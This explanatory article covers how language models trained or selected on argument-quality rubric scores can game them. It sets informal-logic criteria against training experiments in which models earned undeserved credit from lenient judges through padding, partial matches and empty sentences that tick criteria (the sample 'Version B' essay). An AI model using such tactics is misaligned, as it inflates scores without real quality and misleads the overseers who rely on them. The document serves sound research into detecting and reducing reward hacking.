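# Gaming of argument-quality rubrics by optimized language models

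## What is an argument-quality rubric, and what counts as gaming one?

An argument-quality rubric is a written list of criteria for scoring an argument. The criteria might include whether the premises are relevant to the conclusion and whether the writer answers an obvious objection. Teachers have long marked essays this way. Researchers now also have a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) use such rubrics to score arguments written by other language models. They call the scoring model a judge, and they combine its verdicts on the separate criteria into a checklist score.

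Developers can use that score to choose among drafts or to train a model towards higher-scoring ones. The arguments may then get better, or they may only fit the rubric's criteria more closely, which is called rubric gaming. It is a particular worry with moral arguments, because nobody can look up whether their conclusions are right. Most of the experiments on it, however, come from medicine, science, dialogue and general writing, and how far each result applies to ethics has to be judged separately.

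### Premises, conclusions and three criteria

The criteria are older than language models, and most come from informal logic, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* describes as the study of reasoning in real-life settings such as public debate, law and medicine. An argument in this sense consists of premises (the reasons given), a conclusion (the claim those reasons are for) and an inference from the premises to the conclusion. *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of a short argument against the death penalty. Its premises are that everyone, including murderers, has an inalienable right to life and that executing a person violates that right. Its conclusion is unstated, as often happens in ordinary prose. Support is the degree to which the premises, if true, give reason to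 accept the conclusion.

Classical logic has a strict standard for good arguments, called soundness, which requires true premises and a conclusion that cannot be false if they are true. Few arguments about public questions meet it. The philosophers Ralph Johnson and J. Anthony Blair proposed a looser standard in their 1977 textbook *Logical Self-Defense*. A premise is relevant if it gives any support to the conclusion, and acceptable if it is itself worthy of belief. Premises are sufficient if together they give enough support to warrant accepting the conclusion. Hitchcock (2014), in *Groundwork in the Theory of Argumentation*, calls failures of relevance, sufficiency and acceptability irrelevant reason, hasty conclusion and problematic premise, respectively.

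Even relevance takes more judgement than the definition suggests. In one of Johnson and Blair's examples, the Canadian health minister Marc Lalonde faced the charge that his department was promoting corn flakes, a food of little nutritional value. He replied that the milk people eat with them is very nutritious. Johnson and Blair called this reason irrelevant, since the nutrients in milk have no bearing on those in corn flakes. Konishi recounts in *Logically Defending For Publication* (2010) that an anonymous reviewer of the manuscript disagreed. The reviewer thought Lalonde was defending the promotion rather than the corn flakes themselves, which would make the milk a good reason. Johnson and Blair answered that Lalonde had switched the question. Whether the reason counted as relevant depended on which conclusion the reader thought Lalonde was arguing for, and any judge that marks an argument's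 premises as relevant has already made a similar choice.

Trudy Govier, another Canadian philosopher, built her textbook *A Practical Study of Argument* around a close variant: acceptable premises, relevance, and good grounds for the conclusion. In *Arguing Forever?* (1997), she credits the idea to Johnson and Blair. She considers a premise acceptable if it is "reasonable for the person to whom the argument is addressed" to accept it (quoted in Allen 2013). Some philosophers would rather require premises to be true, which is awkward for moral premises because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it is unclear whether moral claims are straightforwardly true or false. In practice people judge moral premises by whether they are reasonable, which requires some account of when a moral judgement is reasonable. A rubric that scores the acceptability of premises either supplies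 that account or leaves it to the judge.

Govier accepts that, under this looser standard, acceptable premises can later turn out to be false and good grounds fall short of proof. A cogent argument, meaning one that meets all the conditions, can therefore have a false conclusion, and two people can hold cogent arguments for opposite conclusions. Thirty years after the textbook, Blair (2007), in *Relevance, Acceptability, and Sufficiency Today*, acknowledged that each criterion had drawn criticism but kept all of them, in much-modified roles.

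Partly because cogent arguments can exist on both sides, Johnson later added that a complete argument must also deal with well-known objections and rival positions. He called this part of an argument its dialectical tier. Govier gives the example of arguing against the sale of a Canadian nuclear reactor to China, which requires answering the people who favour the sale as well as giving good reasons against it. She thinks Johnson is basically right, but she denies that an arguer must answer everyone. The arguer has to work out which objections merit a reply.

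Govier also reports interviews by the psychologist Deanna Kuhn with 160 people about the causes of school failure, reoffending and unemployment. Half of them could not state an objection to their own view. The figure may differ for moral questions, but it suggests why a marker would want a rubric item for objections. Raising an objection is some evidence that a person has thought about the other side, but it is much weaker evidence when the writer is a language model that can produce "critics may object" on any subject.

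### Argumentation schemes

Informal logicians also sort arguments by type. An argumentation scheme is a common pattern of argument, with critical questions for testing its instances. The standard example is the appeal to expert opinion. Walton (2005) sets it out in *Justification of Argumentation Schemes*: E is an expert in domain D; E asserts that A is true; A lies within D; therefore A is plausibly true. Its six critical questions are these. How credible is E as an expert? Is E an expert in the field that A belongs to? What did E actually assert? Is E personally reliable? Do other experts agree? Does E's assertion rest on evidence? Once somebody asks one of these, the argument loses its weight until the arguer answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies the scheme to a student essay that opposes stockpiling nuclear weapons because Einstein warned of the destruction it would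 bring. A judge checking only for the pattern would pass the essay, even though Einstein's expertise was in physics and the politics of weapons is a different field. Walton, Reed and Macagno (2008) present sixty-five schemes in *Argumentation Schemes* and note that defeasible arguments, which new information can overturn, are especially prominent in legal and ethical reasoning. That makes schemes a natural source of rubric items for moral arguments.

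### From criteria to scores

By 2017, researchers in computational argumentation, the field that builds programs to find and assess arguments in text, had many competing notions of argument quality but no common list of its dimensions. Wachsmuth and colleagues surveyed the theories and drew up a taxonomy of fifteen dimensions, made up of overall quality and fourteen others grouped under three aspects. Three experts then used the taxonomy to rate 320 arguments from debate websites.

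| Aspect | Main dimension | Dimensions under it |
|---|---|---|
| Logical | Cogency: the premises are acceptable, relevant and sufficient | Local acceptability: each premise is rationally worthy of belief. Local relevance: each premise counts for or against the conclusion. Local sufficiency: together the premises make it rational to draw the conclusion. |
| Rhetorical | Effectiveness: the text persuades its audience | Credibility: the author comes across as worthy of trust. Emotional appeal: the feelings it stirs make the audience more open. Clarity: the language is correct, unambiguous and to the point. Appropriateness: the style suits the issue. Arrangement: the parts come in the right order. |
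| Dialectical | Reasonableness: the text helps to resolve the issue in a way its audience can accept | Global acceptability: the audience accepts the arguments and how the author puts them. Global relevance: the text helps people reach a conclusion on the issue. Global sufficiency: the text adequately rebuts the objections one could anticipate. |

Johnson and Blair's criteria make up the first row. "Local" dimensions concern the premises and their conclusion, while "global" ones concern the place of the whole text in a debate. Global sufficiency is close to Johnson's dialectical tier, but it requires the author to rebut only the objections that one could foresee. This limit answers Govier's worry that the supply of possible objections may be endless.

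The distinction between logical and rhetorical quality matters most for gaming. Writers on argument have long used "strong" both for arguments that persuade an audience and for arguments that deserve to, and Wachsmuth and colleagues left "strength" out of their taxonomy because its meaning was unclear. They still treat clear wording as a quality in its own right, and it helps readers see which claims support which. A better-written text should therefore score higher on clarity. The problem is when better writing also raises the sufficiency score, even though the premises are no stronger.

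Having a machine score a dimension takes little work. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?*, Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues (2024) gave two 2023 language models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, an issue, a stance, an argument and the experts' definition of one dimension, and had them rate that dimension as high, medium or low. They also tried plainer definitions, written for students with no background in the field. The plainer version of local acceptability was "The reasons are individually believable: they could be true." GPT-3.5 mostly gave medium ratings with the experts' definitions, but rated the same set of arguments high more often with the plainer ones. Those models are long out of date and newer ones may be more consistent, but a score of this kind still depends on the wording of the definition and the choice of judge as well as on the argument.

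Many rubrics use only two verdicts per criterion, met or not met. The score is then the number of criteria met, or a weighted sum if some criteria matter more than others.

### Why use a rubric in ethics?

A program can check arithmetic against the correct answer and test software by running it, but an argument about whether organ donation should be opt-out has no correct answer to check against. Two common ways to judge such arguments are to ask people for a single overall rating and to use a rubric, which is a list of criteria. A rubric lets people assess an argument's support without first settling its conclusion. For example, two people who disagree about euthanasia can still agree that an essay on it ignored the most obvious objection. They can also see which criterion an argument failed and dispute that verdict, which is harder with a bare "6 out of 10". Once a judge model applies the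 rubric, scoring ten thousand arguments is hardly more trouble than scoring ten.

In *Argument Quality Assessment in the Age of Instruction-Following Large Language Models*, Wachsmuth, Lapesa and colleagues (2024) name two main obstacles to assessing argument quality: there are many notions of quality, and people perceive it subjectively. They propose systematically instructing language models in theories of argument and in the setting of the debate, to guide what the models prioritize. Their proposal goes well beyond giving a model a checklist, but a checklist is the simplest version of it.

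A rubric score cannot show which side of a moral question is right. If cogent arguments can exist on both sides, an essay for opt-out donation and an essay against it can both earn full marks without the judge or the reader making a mistake.

### Two arguments about organ donation

An opt-in rule lets doctors take a dead person's organs only if that person had registered as a donor, while an opt-out rule lets them do so unless the person had registered a refusal. Suppose a judge scores short arguments for the opt-out rule, giving one point for each of five things: stating a conclusion, giving two relevant reasons, saying why those reasons suffice, raising an objection, and replying to it.

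Version A:

> Organ donation should be opt-out. Many people who would donate never get round to registering, so under an opt-in rule their organs go unused and patients die who could have lived. A person who objects to donating can opt out by filling in a form, while a patient on the waiting list can do nothing about willing donors who never registered. Some will object that silence is not consent, and that surgeons would take organs from people who had never heard of the rule. This objection is serious, so the state should write to every adult before the rule takes effect, and doctors should ask the family whether the dead person had ever refused. Surgeons would then take organs from an unwilling person only if that person had told neither the state nor the family.

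Version B:

> Organ donation should be opt-out. First, organ donation saves lives. Second, an opt-out system reflects the values of a caring society. Together these reasons are sufficient, because they address both the practical and the ethical side of the question. Some people may object that an opt-out system raises ethical concerns. However, while these concerns deserve respect, they do not outweigh the benefits of an opt-out system.

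| Criterion | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| States a conclusion | met | met |
| Gives two relevant reasons | met | met |
| Says why the reasons suffice | not met | met |
| Raises an objection | met | met |
| Replies to the objection | met | met |
| Checklist score | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Version A deserves to lose its point because it gives two reasons without explaining why they are enough. Version B has a sentence for every criterion, but those sentences have almost no content. Its first reason holds under either rule, and its second expresses approval without explaining it. The objection refers to unspecified concerns, and the reply only asserts that they weigh less. If "opt-out" were replaced with "opt-in" throughout Version B, every sentence would read as well as before, so it gives no reason to prefer one rule to the other. Version A would no longer make sense after the same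 replacement.

A strict judge could deny Version B some of its points. "Organ donation saves lives" is a relevant reason only on a generous reading, and a judge that required a reason to favour opt-out over opt-in would reject it. Version B earns all five points if the judge only checks for sentences of the right kind. None of the five criteria covers acceptability, either. Version A rests on the factual claim that many willing donors never register, and it would keep all its points if that claim were false.

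### What counts as gaming

Rubric gaming is a rise in the checklist score without a matching rise in the quality the rubric is meant to measure, which here is mainly support. If selecting or training for the score moves the output from Version A to Version B, the score rises by a point while the support nearly disappears. Gaming also includes milder cases, in which a slightly better argument gets a much higher score.

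A different revision of Version A could add, "These reasons are enough, because an objector only has to fill in one form and the rule can save a patient's life." The score again rises from 4 to 5, but this time the argument has improved, because the reader learns how the writer weighs one consideration against the other and can dispute it. Both revisions add one point, so no one can tell from the score alone which was made.

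Random error by the judge is different from gaming. A judge might overlook the reply in Version A on one run and give it 3, then notice it on the next and give it 4. Such errors go in both directions, and averaging several runs largely removes them. Averaging doesn't correct Version B's score, because this judge credits the same sentences on every run. Both effects can raise the same score when someone keeps the highest-scoring of many drafts, since some of those scores will be high by luck. Scoring the chosen draft again removes the advantage it got from luck, but any gain from gaming remains.

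Gaming also does not require intent to deceive. A hurried student could write Version B in good faith, and a developer could end up with it by drawing fifty drafts from a model and keeping the top scorer. The definition concerns what happens to the score and the quality, and leaves open what, if anything, the writer intended.

Identifying gaming requires a way to assess an argument's quality apart from its score. A reader can do this unaided for two paragraphs about organ donation. For thousands of longer moral arguments, it takes experts who judge each argument as a whole, or experiments that deliberately weaken an argument and check whether its score falls. When these disagree, there is no answer key to show which is right, because rubrics are used where no answer key exists.

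## Why can a rising rubric score part from quality?

A developer can optimize against a rubric score in two ways. The simpler is best-of-n selection, in which a model writes n drafts of an argument, a judge scores them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. The model does not change, so it could have written the chosen draft anyway.

The other way is reinforcement learning, which changes the model. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used it to train a model on medical and science questions. The model wrote sixteen responses to each question, and a judge scored them against a rubric for that question. An algorithm called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) then adjusted the model so that responses scoring above their group's average became more likely and the others less likely. Researchers call a score used this way the reward. After many rounds,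 a model may routinely write text that it would almost never have written at the start.

Optimization pressure, meaning how strongly the process selects for a high score, grows with the number of drafts or the length of training.

### The reward

The usual reward is a normalized weighted sum, which Gunjal and colleagues write as

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j \, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

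Here x is the prompt, y is the response and k is the number of criteria in the rubric. The weight of criterion j is w_j, and c_j(x,y) is 1 if the judge finds the response meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, so rewards are comparable between a prompt with seven criteria and one with twenty. With equal weights, Version A of the organ donation argument earns 0.8 and Version B earns 1.

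Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Pitfalls got 0.9 and are worded positively ("The response avoids misinformation"), so a response earns the weight by avoiding the fault. Other rubrics give faults a negative weight. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which a response earns the absolute value of that weight when the judge finds the fault absent.

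In both versions c_j is the judge's verdict. Whether the response really meets the criterion affects the reward only through that verdict.

### The best of sixteen drafts

Suppose a draft's score is its quality plus an error, and the two are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. The error includes both random variation between the judge's runs and any consistent tendency to overrate certain phrases. A five-item checklist can produce only six scores, but a continuous score makes the arithmetic easier.

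Variances of independent quantities add, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of sixteen draws from a standard normal distribution is on average 1.77, so the top draft's score is on average about 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.50 above the mean. Quality and error vary equally and count equally towards the score, so each contributes half of that gain, or 1.25 standard deviations. Choosing by quality itself would have gained the developer 1.77 standard deviations of quality.

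The score has risen twice as much as quality, but quality has still risen, and it keeps rising with more drafts. The highest-scoring of a thousand drafts gains about 2.29 standard deviations in both quality and error. A worse judge slows the rise in quality without reversing it. In general, quality's share of the score's rise is the variance of quality divided by the sum of the variances of quality and error. If the error had nine times the variance of quality, that share would be a tenth, and the highest-scoring of sixteen drafts would still be 0.56 standard deviations better in quality than the average draft.

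Quality falls only if high-scoring text contains something that harms it. Suppose the score is the sum of two independent features, support and padding, where padding means sentences that fit the criteria but bury the reasons. Suppose also that quality is support minus h times padding. Picking the highest-scoring of sixteen drafts raises support and padding by 1.25 each, so quality changes by 1.25 × (1 − h). If h is 0.4, the chosen draft is 0.75 better than average, and if h is 1.5, it is about 0.6 worse. In real arguments h probably isn't constant. Including one objection usually improves an argument, but a sixth may make the main reason hard to find. As optimization pressure increases, quality can therefore rise at first and then fall while the score keeps climbing.

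Researchers had measured such a rise and fall before rubric rewards became common. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied reward models, which learn from pairs of responses to predict which one people prefer. Human ratings are expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of humans to generate comparisons for training smaller proxy models. Under both best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning against a proxy, the gold score first rose and then fell. For best-of-n it followed the curve d(α − βd), where α and β are fitted constants and d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the optimized output has moved from the original model's. Gao and colleagues showed that independent normal noise cannot produce the fall. They suspected that it came from features like length, which may go with quality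 in ordinary responses but not in extreme ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same problem in models trained directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with a much larger gold model and found that the amount of comparison data also caps the gain. The cap grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises it by only about 40%. They also found that the whole process behaves much like using noisy evidence to choose among random draws from a normal distribution, which gives some support to the simple arithmetic above.

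The frequency of very large scoring errors also matters. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that if errors are independent of quality and very large ones are rare enough, quality can rise without limit as optimization pressure grows. If very large errors are more common, the top drafts score highly almost entirely because of error, and in the limit they are no better than average. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents this outcome, and a checklist score is bounded because it cannot exceed 1. The bound does not prevent the damage from padding, because the proof that quality can rise assumes errors are independent of quality, which they say seems to fail in practice.

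A bounded score has its own weakness because many good responses tie near the top. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, calculated what happens when a reward ranks most responses correctly but reverses the order of the best ones. The results look acceptable under light optimization but collapse under heavy optimization, when the model mostly writes responses that the reward ranks wrongly. They then tested rubrics that GPT-4.1 had written from the prompts alone. The rubric score matched the reference judge's preference in 66.2% of pairs of weaker responses, but in only 40.3% of pairs of stronger ones. The second figure is below one half because ties counted as mistakes. Their training data covered general, medical and financial prompts. Ties should be at least as common for moral arguments scored on generic criteria, since almost any competent draft states a conclusion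 and raises an objection.

### What each criterion pays

The drafts so far already contained the harmful feature, but the weighted sum also gives a reason to expect training to add it. If p_j is the probability that the judge finds criterion j met, the expected reward is the sum of all w_j p_j divided by the total weight. Raising any p_j by ten percentage points therefore adds a tenth of that criterion's share of the weight, however hard the improvement was to achieve. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) illustrates this with medical advice. If the weights are equal, correctly deciding how urgently a patient needs care adds as much to the reward as a reminder to stay hydrated, even though the decision takes clinical reasoning that the model cannot reliably do and the reminder is easy to add.

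The same holds for arguments. Suppose a rubric has five equally weighted criteria, and a given amount of training could go into either of the two below. The probabilities are invented.

| Criterion | Probability before | Probability after | Gain in expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions an objection | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.11 |
| Gives enough support | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Mentioning objections earns eleven times as much as giving support. To make the two equally attractive, a developer would have to give support eleven times the weight, but the largest ratio between weights in Gunjal and colleagues' scheme is a little over three.

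GRPO doesn't calculate how hard each rubric point is to earn, but comparing drafts within a group still tends to favor the easier points. If one draft in twenty gives enough support for its claims, 44% of groups of sixteen contain no such draft and so have no good example to reinforce. But nearly every group contains some drafts that mention an objection and some that don't, so the model will probably learn to mention an objection before it learns to give enough support.

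Easy criteria soon have little reward left to offer. Once 95% of drafts mention an objection, improving on that criterion can add only 0.01 to the reward, while improving support can still add up to 0.19. Heavy training therefore does eventually favor drafts that score better on the hard criteria, but those scores depend on the judge's verdict. If a sentence like "Together these reasons are sufficient" convinces the judge even some of the time, writing it is a much easier way to gain the remaining reward than finding better reasons.

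*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* makes an argument about the training objective and does not prove that training will behave this way. As a check, the researchers edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and had the judge score them again. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9, no more than the change from rewording an answer. The naming edit mostly failed in science, where 195 of 300 such edits left the reward unchanged because the criteria required things like a derivation, which a name cannot supply. How easily a criterion can be gamed therefore depends a good deal on its wording. "Mentions an objection" resembles the medical criteria, while "Explains why silence can count as consent" is closer to the scientific ones, although a judge can check a derivation more firmly than an explanation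 of consent.

Even when criteria have equal weights, real improvements can raise the score at different rates. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* that a real improvement raises the score, on average, by the criterion's weight multiplied by a gap. The gap is the judge's average score for responses that truly meet the criterion minus its average for those that don't. Suppose a judge passes 95% of arguments that mention an objection and 5% of those that don't, a gap of 0.90, but passes 70% of well-supported arguments and 50% of poorly supported ones, a gap of 0.20. At the same weight, a real improvement in support then raises the score less than a quarter as much as really adding an objection. With a small judge model and yes-or-no verdicts, Fan and colleagues measured an average gap of 0.71, with a standard deviation of about 0.37 across criteria.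 Evening out the gaps isn't a simple fix, because when they did so for graded scores, using the correct labels, the share of response groups that the judge ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%.

### Three sources of divergence

A weak argument can get a high score because of a flaw in the judge, the list of criteria or the way the criterion scores are added up. Developers need to know which one is at fault to repair the reward, and researchers find out by changing one while keeping the other two fixed.

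A judge may give credit for something the response doesn't contain, as when a lenient judge accepts Version B's unnamed "ethical concerns" as an objection. To isolate such errors, Mahmoud and colleagues had three stronger judges from different model families apply the same rubric to the same responses, so any gap between the rewards must come from the judging. Before training began, they compared several candidate judges with the panel's majority vote. GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model that developers often use for this job, gave undeserved credit in 10.3% of its verdicts on medical criteria and 19.8% on science criteria. The stronger GPT-OSS-120B did so in 4.8% and 5.5%. Both judges withheld deserved credit less often than they gave undeserved credit, so the errors do not cancel out. The panel also consists of language models and may share some of these mistakes.

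The rubric may omit something that matters, even if every verdict is correct. The organ donation rubric, for instance, leaves out acceptability. Mahmoud and colleagues look for such omissions by asking strong judges to compare two responses with the rubric and then without it. If the preference flips, either the rubric lacks something or the overall judgement is wrong, and without an answer key it takes further argument to decide which. The rubrics they examined, for medicine and science, put 90.2% of their weight on the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, and only 8.6% on being correct or avoiding a fault. They explain that people can list what a good answer should contain much more easily than all the ways it can go wrong. If a rubric only checks for presence, padding can never lower the score of a correctly judged response. A rubric built on relevance and acceptability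 should be less skewed towards presence, provided that its items require the judge to assess the premises and not just to find them.

When a rubric adds up weighted criteria, an essay may make up for missing an essential criterion by meeting easier ones. Suppose a rubric gives a weight of 1.0 to enough support, 0.7 each to raising an objection and replying to it, and 0.3 each to stating a conclusion and keeping a clear order. An essay that meets everything except support scores 2.0 out of 3.0, or 0.67. An essay that only states its conclusion and supports it scores 0.43. The first essay scores higher even though the judge made no mistake and support has the highest weight. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* calls this compensation and tests for it by keeping every criterion word for word and changing only how the verdicts combine, for example by counting a group of criteria only if all of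 them hold. In medical training runs, that change alone recovered part of the lost quality.

Compensation also departs from the theory behind the criteria. An argument must meet all of Johnson and Blair's conditions, so relevant and believable premises cannot make up for insufficient ones. Adding up the verdicts only lowers the score for a defect that should make the argument fail. Even a judge strict enough to mark Version B down would still have to give the unsupported essay 0.67.

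## What happened when models were trained on rubric scores?

The most detailed training experiments on rubric gaming come from medicine and science. Mahmoud and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, used GRPO to train a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on about 12,500 medical prompts in some runs and about 19,800 science prompts in others. Every prompt had its own rubric, which the model never saw. In each domain, they trained the model once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. The panel of three stronger judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) also scored the responses, but its scores were not used in training.

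### Credit that only the training judge gave

With the weak judge, the training reward rose sharply in both domains. The model did improve, but the panel's score rose much less than the reward and then levelled off. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38, then slipped to 0.36 near the end of training.

To find out how much of the new reward was undeserved, Mahmoud and colleagues compared checkpoints 25 training steps apart. They took every criterion that the training judge credited at the later checkpoint but not at the earlier one, and calculated what share of these, by weight, all three panel members rejected. They call this the exploitation rate:

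$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_{c \in R} w_c}{\sum_{c \in C} w_c}$$

Here C is the set of newly credited criteria across all prompts, R is the subset of C that the whole panel rejects, and w_c is the weight of criterion c. Suppose a judge newly credits an essay with a relevant reason, an objection and a reply, all of equal weight, and the whole panel rejects only the reply. The exploitation rate is then one third.

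Under the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. In repeats of the weak-judge medical run, models of 14 and 32 billion parameters got higher scores from the panel, but the exploitation rate again rose by about 25 percentage points.

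These percentages cover only new credit, not the whole reward. Part of the rise may come from the model running out of real improvements, which would make errors a larger share of new credit even if the judge made no more of them. That probably doesn't explain the whole rise, because the weak-judge model also got worse on an outside test, HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Its score peaked at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain. The strong-judge model kept nearly all of its gain.

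Mahmoud and colleagues also checked the panel against experts' labels for about 3,200 pairs of a response and a criterion in each domain. Panel members scored 79.4 to 81.3 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights "met" and "not met" verdicts equally. The strong training judge was about as accurate as the panel members, scoring 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science. Some of the 15% to 28% may therefore be the panel's mistakes, although this is less likely because all three members had to reject a criterion.

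Measured against expert labels, the weak judge scored only about four points lower than the strong one in medicine and six points lower in science. But the experts had labelled responses from ordinary models, and the weak judge evidently did much worse on responses from a model trained on that judge's verdicts. A developer who chose a judge for its accuracy on ordinary essays could likewise overestimate its accuracy on essays from a model trained to satisfy it.

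### Three kinds of undeserved credit

In 53,447 cases across the four runs, the training judge counted a criterion as met and the whole panel disagreed. Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe in one sentence why each of the training judge's verdicts was wrong, then grouped the descriptions into three kinds. The last column illustrates each kind with an example about essays on opt-out organ donation.

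| Judge's mistake | Share of cases | What happens | Example with an argument rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial credit for a compound criterion | 36.0% | The criterion asks for several things and the judge accepts only some of them. | The criterion is "raises a specific objection and answers it". The essay says that surgeons might take organs from people who had never heard of the rule, and then changes the subject. |
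| Treating the implicit as explicit | 34.6% | The judge fills in a claim or an explanation that the response doesn't contain. | The criterion is "replies to the objection that silence is not consent". The essay never replies, but it mentions an opt-out form elsewhere, and the judge works out a reply from that. |
| Imprecise matching | 29.4% | The judge accepts a related idea, or anything on the right topic. | The criterion is "explains why silence can count as consent". The essay explains why consent matters in medicine. |

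The mix of grading mistakes hardly changed during training, between domains or between judges, though the weak judge made about seven times as many as the strong one. In nearly a third of them, the judge passed a response that met only one of a criterion's two required parts. The grading instructions already required a response to meet every part of a criterion, so repeating that instruction in an argument rubric probably won't be enough. Splitting compound criteria might help more. For example, "The premises are acceptable, relevant and sufficient" could become three separate criteria.

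It is harder to rule out a judge filling in missing content when it grades arguments than when it grades medical advice. If a rubric requires a response to recommend a blood test, the judge only has to check whether the recommendation is there. But arguments routinely leave premises unstated, and the earlier example about the death penalty left out even its conclusion. A judge that filled no gaps would fail many good arguments, while one that filled them generously would credit the writer with the judge's own reasoning. A model that can produce the standard arguments in the organ donation debate can fill almost any gap.

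### What a better judge did not fix

Mahmoud and colleagues then asked the panel to compare the trained model's responses with the untrained model's in the medical run with the strong judge, where undeserved credit was least common. The panel's judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they were given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they were not.

| Quality, rated from 1 to 7 without the rubric | Untrained model | Trained model |
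|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Using a stronger judge reduced the damage. In medicine, overall quality fell by about 2.3 points under the weak judge and about 1 point under the strong one. In science, it fell by about 1.7 points under the weak judge and 0.3 under the strong one. Even in science with the strong judge, the trained model won only 37.6% of the comparisons made without a rubric.

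The judges without the rubric still had instructions to rate the first five qualities in the table before giving an overall score, and to count false claims, so the comparison was not quite between a rubric and a free overall judgement. They were also told that a long list with several errors should score lower than a short, accurate response, which favoured the untrained model. Even so, all three judges agreed on the direction of the change, and a drop of nearly three points in conciseness is hard to attribute to the wording of the instructions.

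A likely cause is that the rubrics put 90.2% of their weight on criteria that reward the presence of something. During training, the share of these presence criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%. The share fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%, for absence criteria, which reward being correct or avoiding a fault. It rose most for safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor, from 25.6% to 60.4%. Criteria for specific factual statements carried about half of the total weight, but the share met rose only from 21.1% to 33.7%. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which training favours the points that are easiest to earn.

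Meanwhile the average response grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. As responses to a given prompt met more presence criteria, they contained more claims and more false ones, but the proportion of false claims stayed about the same. The judges were counting errors, and they seem to have found more because the model made more claims, not because it became more careless with each one.

Extra text may harm a moral argument differently from medical advice, where one false statement can hurt a patient even if everything else is right. A bad reason in an essay usually doesn't weaken the support from the good reasons unless they depend on it, but it makes them harder to find, and a reader may mistake it for the main reason. Training on an argument rubric with mostly presence criteria might therefore harm an essay's clarity more than the support for its conclusion, and a developer who measured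 only one of these could misjudge the effect of the training.

Mahmoud and colleagues call this analysis correlational. They did not test the effect directly by changing a rubric's balance and training again. They repeated the comparison on HealthBench prompts, whose rubrics put 76.1% of their weight on presence, and overall quality fell by only about a quarter of a point. They consider the smaller effects consistent with the better balance. But the model had not trained on those rubrics, so their balance cannot explain why its responses deteriorated less. A simpler explanation is length, since responses to these prompts grew by a factor of 1.7 rather than nearly 3.

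They also trained only once in each setting. Their error bars cover variation between prompts, and a second run could have gone differently.

### Spotting the problem without a panel

Calling three frontier models for every criterion at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a cheaper measure, the self-internalization gap, which needs only the model in training. They put the rubric in the model's prompt and have it write ten responses. They then calculate how probable the same model finds those responses with the rubric in the prompt and without it. The gap is the average difference in log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word):

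$$\Delta = \text{average of } \left(\ell_{\text{without rubric}} - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}\right)$$

The gap is normally negative. The closer it gets to zero, the more the model writes as if it had been given the rubric.

In all four runs, the gap closely tracked the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and was closest to zero within 100 steps of that score's peak. In the weak-judge runs, the gap and the panel's score both peaked partway through training, while the training reward kept rising until the end or close to it. A developer could therefore have used the gap to tell roughly when to stop training.

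The gap does not measure qualities that the rubric leaves out. In the strong-judge runs, it kept closing until the last checkpoint, but by then judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model. A model can learn an incomplete rubric perfectly and still write worse answers.

In the same measurements, the untrained model scored 0.75 on the medical prompts when given the rubric, about twice the best score it reached without the rubric after weak-judge training. It could already meet most of the criteria but lacked information about which ones applied. That is hard to learn when every prompt has a different rubric. A generic argument rubric requires a relevant reason, an objection and a reply whatever the topic, so a model could learn the entire list, and gaming could start sooner.

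### Planting a bias in the judge

With an ordinary judge, nobody knows beforehand which mistakes a model will learn to exploit. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got round this by planting a bias of their own. Their test environment, CHERRL, adds a bonus to the usual rubric score whenever a second judge detects a chosen feature in the response:

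$$\text{reward} = \text{rubric score} + \alpha b$$

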